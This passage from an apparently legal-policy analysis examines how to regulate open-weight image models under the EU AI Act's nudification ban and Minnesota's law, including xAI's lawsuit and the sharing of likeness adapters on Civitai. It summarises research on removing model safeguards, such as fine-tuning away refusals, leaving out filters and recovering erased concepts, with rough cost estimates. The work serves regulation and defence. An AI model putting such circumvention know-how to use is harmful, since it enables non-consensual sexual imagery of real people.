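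The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about dual-use biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. The filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

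Training on three hundred million fragments takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A chip rented at $2 an hour would finish in under nine hours, for about $17. An attacker would also have to find the specialist text and know how to train a model, and those are probably the larger obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that data filtering outlasts other safeguards against a cheap attack, but not whether filtering would stop a group with $50,000 and a trained biologist.

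Data filtering has worked much worse for image models. In the experiment with children in glasses, Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even if filtering had been perfect. They concluded that current filtering gives open-weight models no protection. The difference from the biology result makes sense, because a laboratory protocol consists of many specific facts that a model can't easily guess, whereas an image model can combine things it already knows.

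Developers can also try to erase a concept from a finished image model. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested several such methods and recovered the erased concepts from all of them, using specially learned inputs without changing the weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the worst case in 2025, before releasing its open-weight text model gpt-oss. OpenAI's staff trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model did less well than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance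 the frontier.

OpenAI's test suits an open release better than prompting the unaltered model, because it imitates what a capable attacker would do with the weights. The staff who ran it also knew more about training such a model than most attackers would. Its weakness is that OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the attacks and judged the results. The result applies only to that model and to 2025 training methods.

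### "Without requiring significant technical modification"

This phrase affects the developer of an open-weight model in two provisions. In Article 5(1a), which Jarovsky reproduces, it limits which output counts as the system's own. In recital 12 of the European Union's regulation, almost the same words limit which ways of bypassing a safeguard the provider must foresee. The developer has a good defence if removing a safeguard counts as significant. Otherwise, the output still counts as the system's own and the safeguard looks inadequate.

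A regulator could treat only changes to the weights as significant, and disregard changes to the surrounding software. This rule is easy to apply. A developer that relied on a detachable filter would be in breach, while one that added refusal training would comply, even if someone else could undo the training for 20 cents. Some attacks are hard to classify. The erased concepts came back without any change to the weights, and an adapter changes what the model does but leaves the original file untouched.

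Another reading is that a modification is significant if it gives the model a new ability, but not if it only exposes one it already had. A model trained on nudes and then trained to refuse would be in breach, while one trained without them might not be. This would reward developers who remove such images from their training data. But image models combine what they have learned, so experts would argue about whether an ability was new.

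The third possibility is to measure effort, which could mean skill, money, time or computing power. The table gives rough estimates for an image model that runs on a home computer.

| Modification | Skill | Money | Time | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a separate filter | Following instructions | None | Minutes | None |
| Loading a stranger's adapter | Following instructions | None | Minutes | Almost none |
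| Fine-tuning away refusals | Moderate | A few dollars | Hours | Very little |
| Retraining a concept that the developer filtered out | High | Hundreds of dollars or more | Days or weeks | Little |

Skill and time are realistic measures for the first person who makes a modification, but they soon stop applying to anyone else, because that person can upload the result and the next user only has to load it. Money has the advantage that a court can check it against receipts and prices, provided the law specifies whether to count the attacker's own working hours. None of these modifications would use enough computing power to count as significant by that measure.

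The European Commission nevertheless chose computing power as the measure for a similar question in July 2025. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's non-binding guidelines cover when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. This happens if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the most capable models and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The law firm says the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

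Gomes objects that this creates a blind spot, since the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. The threshold relieves small modifiers in one part of the AI Act, but under the image ban it would leave the original developer responsible for modifications too small to count as significant. A third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations costs about $46,000 on the assumptions used above, and is about 2,700 times the amount of retraining that the filtered biology models withstood. A developer would have to build safeguards that survive any cheaper attack. No published method comes close, so the threshold would amount to a ban on open image models.

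The European Commission can still settle this in the final version of its guidelines on the image ban. It would do best to measure the total cost, including labour, to the first person who succeeds with the tools available on the day of release. It should at least avoid borrowing the computing test.

### Recital 12 and open-source releases

Under recital 12, when users get around a safeguard, the provider is expected to correct the problem only if the corrective measures are reasonable for that system and the way it was released, "such as open-source releases". A developer of an open-weight model could read this as removing the duty entirely, arguing that no correction is reasonable because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

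After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still withdraw a faulty version from its own page, fix the next one, publish a better filter for businesses that build on the model, and warn the sites that host copies. These steps won't stop someone who already has the file and means to misuse it, but they can help with the many people who download the model from its official page months after release or use it through somebody else's app. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open models are difficult to monitor after release and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

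The recital mentions open-source releases only in connection with correction. Preventive measures must still be both reasonable for the system and demonstrably effective, and developers of open image models may meet the first condition but not the second. A developer could adopt every safeguard known to researchers and still be unable to show that the output had become much less likely, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. Whether the ban permits capable open image models depends on which condition a court considers decisive.

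Compliance should probably depend on what is "reasonable" for an open release, since a law meant to prohibit open image models would be unlikely to mention open-source releases as something to take into account. On this view, a developer complies if it builds the best available protection into the weights and ships a working filter, but not if it relies on a filter alone when better protection was available. A court could instead reason that a developer who knows it cannot correct mistakes after release must take more care to prevent them.

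The ban is also hard to apply to open weights because it covers AI systems, which may not include bare weights. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish blog about internet freedom, Alexandersson (2026) points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open source does not cover prohibited systems, but he doubts that bare weights count as a system. The AI Act's original preamble supports that doubt by stating that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recital 12, however, treats an open-source release as one way to distribute a system.

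The most likely compromise is to count weights as a system only if they are published with a program ready to run them. This would be perverse, because a developer could escape the ban by leaving out the interface, and the filter with it. Drafters who want to cover open releases should therefore name model weights in the text.

It is unclear how the image ban applies to models already in circulation. The AI Act defines placing something on the market as making it available there for the first time, so the developer of a model published in 2024 could argue that it did so before the ban existed. A regulator could answer that every new download from the developer's page after 2 December 2026 is a fresh supply. Recital 39 of the European Union's regulation settles a similar point for high-risk systems by giving later copies of an unchanged system the same grace period as the first copy. The recitals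 on the image ban contain no such rule. A sensible rule would exempt copies outside the developer's control but not those it still offers.

### Who bears the cost

Opponents of a strict rule argue that it would in practice ban capable open models. Köver reports a warning from AlgorithmWatch that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Gomes also points to the interests of poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of these offer the specialised chips that AI needs. A government without such chips can still download a small model and adapt it to a local language.

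The evidence on durability supports these critics on image models. If every known safeguard can be removed easily, a rule that requires a lasting one is in effect a ban. However, the benefits of open weights are less certain for image models than for text models. A local-language assistant for a public service and a photorealistic picture generator both depend on open weights, but the picture generator would be easier to do without.

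From the point of view of the people depicted, a developer that publishes weights without lasting safeguards keeps the benefits of release, such as reputation, free improvements and customers for its other products, and leaves them to find and report the images. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to measure success by prevention rather than by the number of images removed. They note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove such images, whereas new American and British rules allow 48 hours. Faster removal would help with images that people post on platforms, but not with those circulating in private chats.

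Gomes mainly argues that restriction moves the problem to less visible places. If people can't get open models through official channels, he expects some of them to turn to informal copies, foreign providers and unapproved tools, which nobody audits. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of American AI chips past export controls, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

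These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many give up. A company counts toward the 69% even if it suspects only one employee out of 5,000. Chip smugglers also stand to make a great deal of money, unlike a teenager who wants a picture of a classmate. If a restriction deters eight of ten such teenagers and drives the other two to a hidden forum, the police will find it harder to trace those two, but eight classmates are better off. Displacement is a stronger objection for weapons and cyberattacks, where the users who matter most will go to the most trouble to evade restrictions.

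Gomes would rather put controls in the hardware, with chips that can prove what software they are running. This might work for large data centres in a few years, but it is unlikely to help with image models, because people run and fine-tune them on the graphics cards they already own.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that critics of open models should have to show this added harm. OpenAI used the same idea when it compared its misused model with other open models.

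AI Forensics found, in a test on Hugging Face that Stan reported, that existing nudification tools are already harmful. A developer could fairly ask how much harm another tool would add. A model only as good as the existing ones may add very little, and prohibiting it would still deprive its lawful users of some benefit.

But "equally good" leaves out much of the problem. A new model may need one photograph where older ones needed twenty, run on a phone or produce video. With each of these changes, more people will bother to make an abusive picture, even if it was technically possible before. Abusers also seem to favor a few models, such as the two main families used on 4chan, so the safeguards in the next popular family could affect a large share of the abuse.

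As with uplift, comparing each model with the last one lets harm build up. If a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing harm, harm could be 63% higher after ten releases, even if every developer complied. A drafter could prevent this by leaving other AI models out of the comparison, as SB 53 does, or by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

Marginal risk is most useful for deciding how much a safeguard is worth. If an easily added safeguard makes a new model less convenient for abuse than existing models, the developer should include it, because leaving it out would attract abusers. If the safeguard ruins the model for lawful work and abusers can use last year's model instead, requiring it achieves little. Marginal risk is a poor complete defence, because it excuses a developer's carelessness if earlier developers were also careless.

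### Three drafts applied to case C

Suppose the developer in case C wants to publish a model that makes realistic pictures of people. It comes with a separate filter that stops nearly all forbidden requests.

**Draft 1 (any capability)** reads, "Nobody may publish a model that can produce the forbidden output." If "can" includes what the model could do after retraining, this is the modification standard, and publishing the model is illegal whatever its safeguards. A legislature that wants this result should say openly that it is banning capable open image models, and debate the drawbacks.

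Draft 2 regulates capability as released: "Nobody may publish a model that produces the forbidden output in the form in which it is published." An assessor downloads the package, leaves the filter on and tests it as they would test a hosted editor. If the filter lets through one attempt in 10,000 and the law permits that rate, the release is legal, even though an abuser can remove the filter within minutes. The legislature could close this gap by requiring tests of the weights without the filter. Developers would then need refusal training or clean training data to pass, but a model could still pass with protection that someone could remove in an evening.

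**Draft 3** covers what a model can do after someone modifies it for less than a stated cost: "Nobody may publish a model if a competent person could, for less than $1,000, make it produce the forbidden output in at least one of 100 attempts." The cost includes rented chips, data, and labour at $50 an hour. The table applies this draft to three versions of the model, using invented but plausible figures.

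| Safeguards | Hours of work | Labour | Chips and data | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter only | 0.5 | $25 | $0 | $25 | Banned |
| Filter and refusal training | 6 | $300 | $20 | $320 | Banned |
| Filter, refusal training and nudity removed from the training data | 60 | $3,000 | $400 | $3,400 | Allowed |

The result depends heavily on whether the law counts labour. If it counted only chips and data, the third version would cost $400 to modify and would be illegal too. The result also depends on which adapters already exist. If an adapter made for the developer's previous model works on the new one, modifying the new model takes only a few minutes' work, whatever the developer did to its training data. The assessor should therefore try publicly available adapters before paying for new training.

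Draft 3 gives developers a reason to invest in better safeguards, and they can estimate the cost of an attack before release. The law has to use the cost on the release date. If attack costs halved every year, the model that cost $3,400 to attack would fall below the $1,000 threshold after about 21 months. If the rule still applied then, the developer would be breaking the law because of a file it could no longer withdraw.

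The biggest weakness of a cost limit is that people can share modified models. If one person spends $3,400 removing the safeguards and uploads the result, and 10,000 people download it, the average cost is 34 cents each. Such a limit therefore deters people from removing the safeguards on their own, though the operator of a profitable undressing website would readily pay $3,400. The limit only delays the first public version, and that delay is more useful if hosting sites remove such files quickly.

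The legislature also has to set the figure with the research in mind. At $100, the draft would catch models that depend on a detachable filter and allow those with refusal training. At $1,000, it would require data filtering, and the experiments on image models leave some doubt whether undoing even that would cost an attacker so much. At $50,000, no capable image model could pass with today's methods, so draft 3 would have the same effect as draft 1. For a text model that could help with weapons, a limit of $50,000 or more could be justified because a single successful attack might kill thousands of people. Developers would also be more likely to meet that limit with text models, since removing specialist knowledge from the training data has worked better than removing nudity.

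## Who answers for fine-tuned models and adapters

Someone who makes an abusive picture with open weights usually depends on the work of several other people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) trace the usual route in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. A developer releases a model and a website hosts it. Other people fine-tune it and upload their versions, often to the same website. Some users run these models themselves, while others use an undressing app or another service that runs them. A drafter can place a duty at any of these points.

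| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What prevention costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | That some people will misuse the model, but not who | Training data and safeguards, until release | Filtering, testing and perhaps a worse model |
| Person who fine-tunes | Whose photographs they used, and whether that person agreed | The new file, until others copy it | Almost nothing |
| Hosting site | File names, tags, sample pictures and complaints | Whether the public can find and download the file | Moderators, scanning tools and some lost traffic |
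| Service that runs the file | Every request and every picture | Whether to carry out a request | A filter and some wrongly blocked customers |
| User | Who is in the picture and why they want it | What they ask for | Nothing |

Users and the people who fine-tune models could prevent the harm most easily, but they are numerous, often anonymous and rarely able to pay damages. The original developer is easier to find but knows the least about any particular image.

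Developers influence what others build, as two versions of Stable Diffusion show. Stability AI trained the first on web pictures that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual variants of the first version on Civitai, a site where people share image models and adapters, and only 186 of the second. This is mostly because people built far fewer variants of any kind on the second version, but the share that was sexual also fell, from about a third to a sixth. Filtering may be one reason the second version was unpopular, since forum users complained that it depicted celebrities and nudity poorly.

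A service that runs other people's files can learn a lot about its users. Hugging Face lets people publish small apps, called Spaces, which run on its own computers. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) published image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. Some users may have reworded a failed request several times, so the share of users making such requests could be lower. But any operator who looked at a week of requests would have noticed the problem. A senator asked Hugging Face what it reviewed before such tools became public, in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

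### The Oxford study of likeness models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many files like the one in case D, an adapter trained on one real person's photographs, are publicly available. They counted the models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that such models are almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439, at least 80% of which were adapters. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

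Researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of open models, hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women.

Many uploaders wrote that they had used as few as 20 photographs to make such a file. According to one video tutorial, a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory could produce a result in 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from descriptions and tutorials and did not train an adapter themselves.

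Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar total in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, estimating that about 15% of Civitai's 221,304 adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people.

Neither study shows how many people used the files for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so they had reason to avoid the "nude" tag. Public libraries also provide little evidence about the abuse of private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 55.8% of the abusive pictures and videos on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities. A person who trains an adapter on pictures of a former partner does not need to upload it, and an image editor that works from a single photograph does not need an adapter.

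A few people uploaded many of the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, about half had uploaded only one, and one user had uploaded 975. A host could therefore slow the supply noticeably by banning a few accounts.

### Civitai's ban and where the files went

Hawkins and colleagues explain that Civitai's earlier policy applied to the sample pictures on a model's page but not to what the model could produce. So an uploader whose samples showed a clothed actress broke no rule, even if the description hinted at other uses.

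In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May it announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The update also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week.

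The payment companies were probably the decisive influence. *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) explains that the American statute requires platforms to remove intimate pictures after a complaint. That requirement does not cover adapters, because an adapter is not a picture. The AI Act did not yet contain its ban. New laws may still have mattered indirectly by making payment companies more nervous.

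Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A separate website listed which file was which. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of these files stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which then restricted celebrity models under pressure from its own payment companies.

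*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found the same pattern across eight sites. It identified 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses the main sites prohibit or restrict. About 12% remained available after the original site had banned them, largely through CivArchive, which publishes no content policy and links to copies elsewhere. Only 935 of the models imitated real people, so the 12% figure may not hold for likeness adapters.

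These results don't show that the ban failed. The copies that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the deleted files, and someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name will not find them. People may hold many more copies privately, but a teenager acting on impulse is less likely to get those. Hosts could also do more to stop people from uploading deleted files again. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so other sites could easily check uploads against a shared list of banned hashes. Changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, but many uploaders would not bother or know how.

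### When a modifier becomes a provider

A law that puts duties on developers has to specify whether someone who changes a model becomes a developer too. Two prominent rules base this on the compute used for the change. The European Commission's rule sets the threshold at a third of the original training compute, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for most models if the modifier doesn't know the original figure.

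Under California's vetoed SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Otherwise, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to guard against the critical harm it might cause.

Training an adapter takes far less computation than either threshold. If it takes 15 minutes on a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is faster than most home computers, it uses 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. To reach the lower threshold, a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, a hobbyist would have to train about 93,000 adapters, which would take more than two and a half years without a break. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024. On the same assumption, these together used about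 half of one per cent of SB 1047's threshold.

But a single adapter can give a model an ability it lacked. A model that can produce nudes of invented people cannot depict a particular nurse from a written prompt if its training data included no images of her. Twenty photographs of her and fifteen minutes are enough to train an adapter that lets it do so.

The compute thresholds make more sense for the duties they were written for. The Commission's guidelines mainly concern documentation and copyright, and it would be pointless to require technical documentation from everyone who fine-tunes a model to draw in watercolour. SB 1047 covered models whose dangerous abilities were likely to come mostly from the original training.

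Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, becomes its provider, even if they do no training. Under the Act's 2026 amendments, the original provider then stops being the provider of that system but usually has to give the new provider information and technical access.

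This rule applies only to high-risk systems, but the image ban is one of the Act's prohibited practices. Under the ban, a business that builds an undressing app on somebody else's model is a provider in its own right, because it puts a new system on the market. A hobbyist who shares an adapter may not be a provider, even if a court counted the adapter as a system, because the Act defines supply on the market as commercial activity.

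A drafter could instead write a test for what the modification added. An assessor would run the same prompts with and without the adapter. If the original model produces a recognisable likeness of the nurse in none of 300 attempts, and the model with the adapter does so in 240, the adapter's maker has added the likeness. To avoid making a forbidden picture of her, the assessor can test for the likeness using clothed pictures and check separately whether the model with the adapter produces nudes of invented adults.

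### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

Some companies fine-tune models for customers on their own computers, so they can inspect the training examples and test the result before the customer gets it.

Checking adapters need not cost much. If a test picture costs a fifth of a cent, 50 pictures would cost ten cents per adapter and about $45,000 for all the adapters trained on Civitai in 2024. Human review of the suspicious ones would cost extra.

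Consent is the difficult question for image models. A nudity filter won't catch an adapter trained on clothed holiday photographs. The service could detect that all the photographs show one realistic face, then ask the customer to prove that it is their own, perhaps with a live picture, or to show the person's permission. An actor with a licence would have to upload a document. That burden seems reasonable, although these checks collect sensitive data and people will try to forge the permission.

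Fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can weaken a text model's refusals, so inspecting the examples isn't enough. The fine-tuning service should also run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, and refuse to serve a model that does much worse afterward.

The company's control also depends on whether the customer can download the adapter. If the adapter stays on the company's computers, the company can watch how people use it and switch it off later. If the customer can download it, the company should carry out its checks first, as with any release of open weights. Individuals also make models to order. Wang and colleagues traced a group of 668 models to an operation that had completed 914 commissions. Someone who takes such an order knows what the customer wants and has little excuse for not asking about consent.

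### Licences and terms of use

Many developers forbid abusive uses in a licence or an acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose. A separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with such a licence, and Chae and colleagues expect that the licence will often prevail.

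Even a consistent licence may be hard to enforce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States, so a developer may have nothing to license. The terms might still work as a contract, but only against people who agreed to them, which may exclude someone who gets a copy from a third party. At the time, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make the kind of images its licence prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of nudification websites. Louk, a deputy in that office, writes in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026) that such sites used open models retrained for the purpose.

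Terms of use help a host justify removing a file, because it can point to a rule the uploader accepted. But the host can also apply those terms selectively. 404 Media found that Hugging Face removed models that made China's president sing, partly because they broke the terms of another piece of software, but left up similar models of President Biden.

The person in the picture is not a party to the licence and usually can't enforce it. A legislature should therefore write the prohibition into law, as Henderson and Lemley recommend, and not count a licence by itself as a safeguard.

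### Three ways to allocate responsibility

Suppose a man trains an adapter on 20 holiday photographs of a former colleague and uploads it to a public library. A stranger finds the adapter and uses it to make nude pictures of her on a website that runs adapters. The man's adapter is an example of case D.

**The original developer answers for foreseeable derivatives.** Given the Oxford figures, the developer of any popular image model could hardly call such an adapter unforeseeable, and the colleague would have a defendant who can pay damages. But the developer could not have stopped the man from adding her likeness, because that works on almost any model that draws people well. It could have made nudity harder to produce, but another person's adapter might restore it. Holding the developer liable anyway would amount to a ban on open image models, while holding it liable only for leaving out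 reasonable protection would add little to a duty to take care before release.

**Whoever adds the capability answers.** This rule puts the duty on the man, who knew whose photographs he was using and that she had not agreed. It also spares an actor who commissions an identical file. The man can object that his adapter only supplied a face and that the nudity came from the original model, or from a second adapter intended for images of invented people. A drafter can close this gap by counting what a file does in combination with widely used models, but the rule would then cover every realistic likeness adapter, including the two of Vladimir Putin that Civitai deleted. It would need a further condition, such as that the maker knows people are likely to use the file for nudes. Even then, the colleague may never learn who made the adapter.

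**Hosts are responsible for a file once they are notified about it, or without notice if it was made to produce the forbidden output.** Once the colleague complains, the library has to remove the adapter and block identical copies. If the man posted nude samples, the library should have acted before she complained, because the page showed the adapter's purpose. If he called the file "Test model", she may never find it and the library may have no reason to check it. A host that risks liability only for leaving files up will also tend to comply with every complaint, including a false one against the actor's file, so uploaders need a way to show consent and have a file restored.

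These rules work better together than separately. The man should answer for publishing the adapter if he knew how people were likely to use it, and the library should answer for ignoring a complaint or the adapter's obvious purpose. The developer should answer only for the protection it left out when it released the model. After the stranger, the best party for the colleague to sue over the nude pictures is the website that made them, because it received the request, ran the adapter and could have refused.

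## Checking a ban against free expression and fair notice

A capability rule for image generators limits which pictures people can make, so it restricts expression even if most of the pictures it prevents are abusive. The US First Amendment protects pictures as well as words. American law also requires fair notice, meaning people must be able to work out in advance what a statute forbids. xAI is challenging Minnesota's nudification ban under the First Amendment in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal lawsuit it filed against the state's attorney general on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect.

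### xAI's objections

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without their consent. It objects to the way the statute goes about it. The Minnesota Attorney General answered the company's main arguments in August.

Minnesota's ban on nudification may cover a realistic edit that takes off a man's shirt, because the state's criminal code counts the breast "of a human being", not only a woman's, as an intimate part. xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The company also objects that the ban has no exception for political, journalistic, artistic or medical pictures, or for adults who consent.

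Liability is also strict. According to the summary of the complaint by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, it depends only on whether a user managed to create a covered image. There is no safe harbour, so a provider can be liable even if it prohibits nudification and enforces the prohibition. If the hosted editor's filter stops 98% of abusive requests but lets through 200 a day, and 1% of those come from Minnesota, the two daily violations could cost the provider up to $1 million a day. A court might impose far less, but a cautious company would switch the feature off in Minnesota. Grok had already changed in the state before the first major ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

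Finally, xAI argues that narrower laws already exist. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's deepfake statute punish people who spread such images without restricting the tools that make them.

### What the courts have ruled

No court has yet decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block the law before it took effect. xAI had made the request only two days earlier, nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and Frank reasoned in his *Order* (2026) that the delay suggested no immediate harm.

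On 4 September, Judge Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay, and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He left the constitutional question for later (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

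The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 2 October. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The state's motion to dismiss the lawsuit has been on hold since September.

The October order is a small point in xAI's favour. Judges normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law, and the Eighth Circuit also requires proof of irreparable harm, even in free-speech cases. In February it had refused to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reported. The judges in xAI's case therefore probably disagreed with Frank about harm and saw some merit in the company's constitutional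 arguments, though nobody outside the court knows which ones.

### Is an image generator speech or a product?

Minnesota's most ambitious argument is that the First Amendment does not protect xAI here at all. On this view, xAI supplies a tool, its users make the pictures, and the ban regulates a feature of the tool. The Attorney General adds that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights, because xAI forbids users to nudify people and has sued some of them for doing so.

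Several decisions about software support the state. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against the publisher of a program for decrypting DVDs. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a case about the ban on tools for breaking copy protection, the D.C. Circuit compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which it distinguished from reading the books. The Attorney General also cites a 2026 ruling in which the Third Circuit found computer code for 3D-printed guns not to be expressive.

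*Corley* helps Minnesota less than it appears to. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate. It upheld the order because the order targeted what the program made a computer do, but it still reviewed the order under the First Amendment.

The comparison is also weak for a more basic reason: an image generator makes pictures, which are themselves expression, while a decryption program opens a disc and a gun file helps to make a gun. A law against cameras that can photograph politicians would plainly restrict speech, even though cameras, like image generators, are products. xAI cites a 1983 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The Attorney General replies that the challenger in that case was a newspaper defending its own speech.

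That reply is correct about the case, but it would lead to an odd rule under which a company that encouraged nudification could defend its customers' freedom of expression, while one that forbade it could not. A court could more sensibly treat Grok Imagine as a product when somebody sues over an injury, and still examine how a ban on it would affect users' speech.

### Section 230 and interstate commerce

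xAI relies on the First Amendment alone. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists no claim under Section 230 or on interstate commerce. Another company could still raise either against a similar law.

Section 230 covers only other people's content, so a claim under it would depend on who creates a generated picture. Minnesota has made its own position harder by stressing that users create the pictures, which it does to show that xAI is not a speaker. It also quotes a Ninth Circuit opinion about tools that facilitate other people's content, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a Section 230 case that the website won. But the more xAI claims the pictures as its own speech, the weaker its Section 230 claim would become.

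The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine stops states from discriminating against trade with other states or burdening it excessively. xAI used it against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the company argued that the law covers any AI system that affects even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it.

In the Minnesota case, the US Department of Justice came closest to making this argument. Constantin reported that the department filed a statement on 18 August arguing that the ban goes further than federal law, but took no side on the injunction. According to Gizmodo, the department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back the industry.

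A commerce claim would face two obstacles. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Also, if xAI can change Grok in Minnesota alone, the ban does not force it to change the product everywhere.

### Which level of scrutiny applies

American judges test a restriction on speech more strictly if it depends on what the speech conveys. A content-based law usually faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a substantial interest it would achieve less effectively otherwise, and that the law doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

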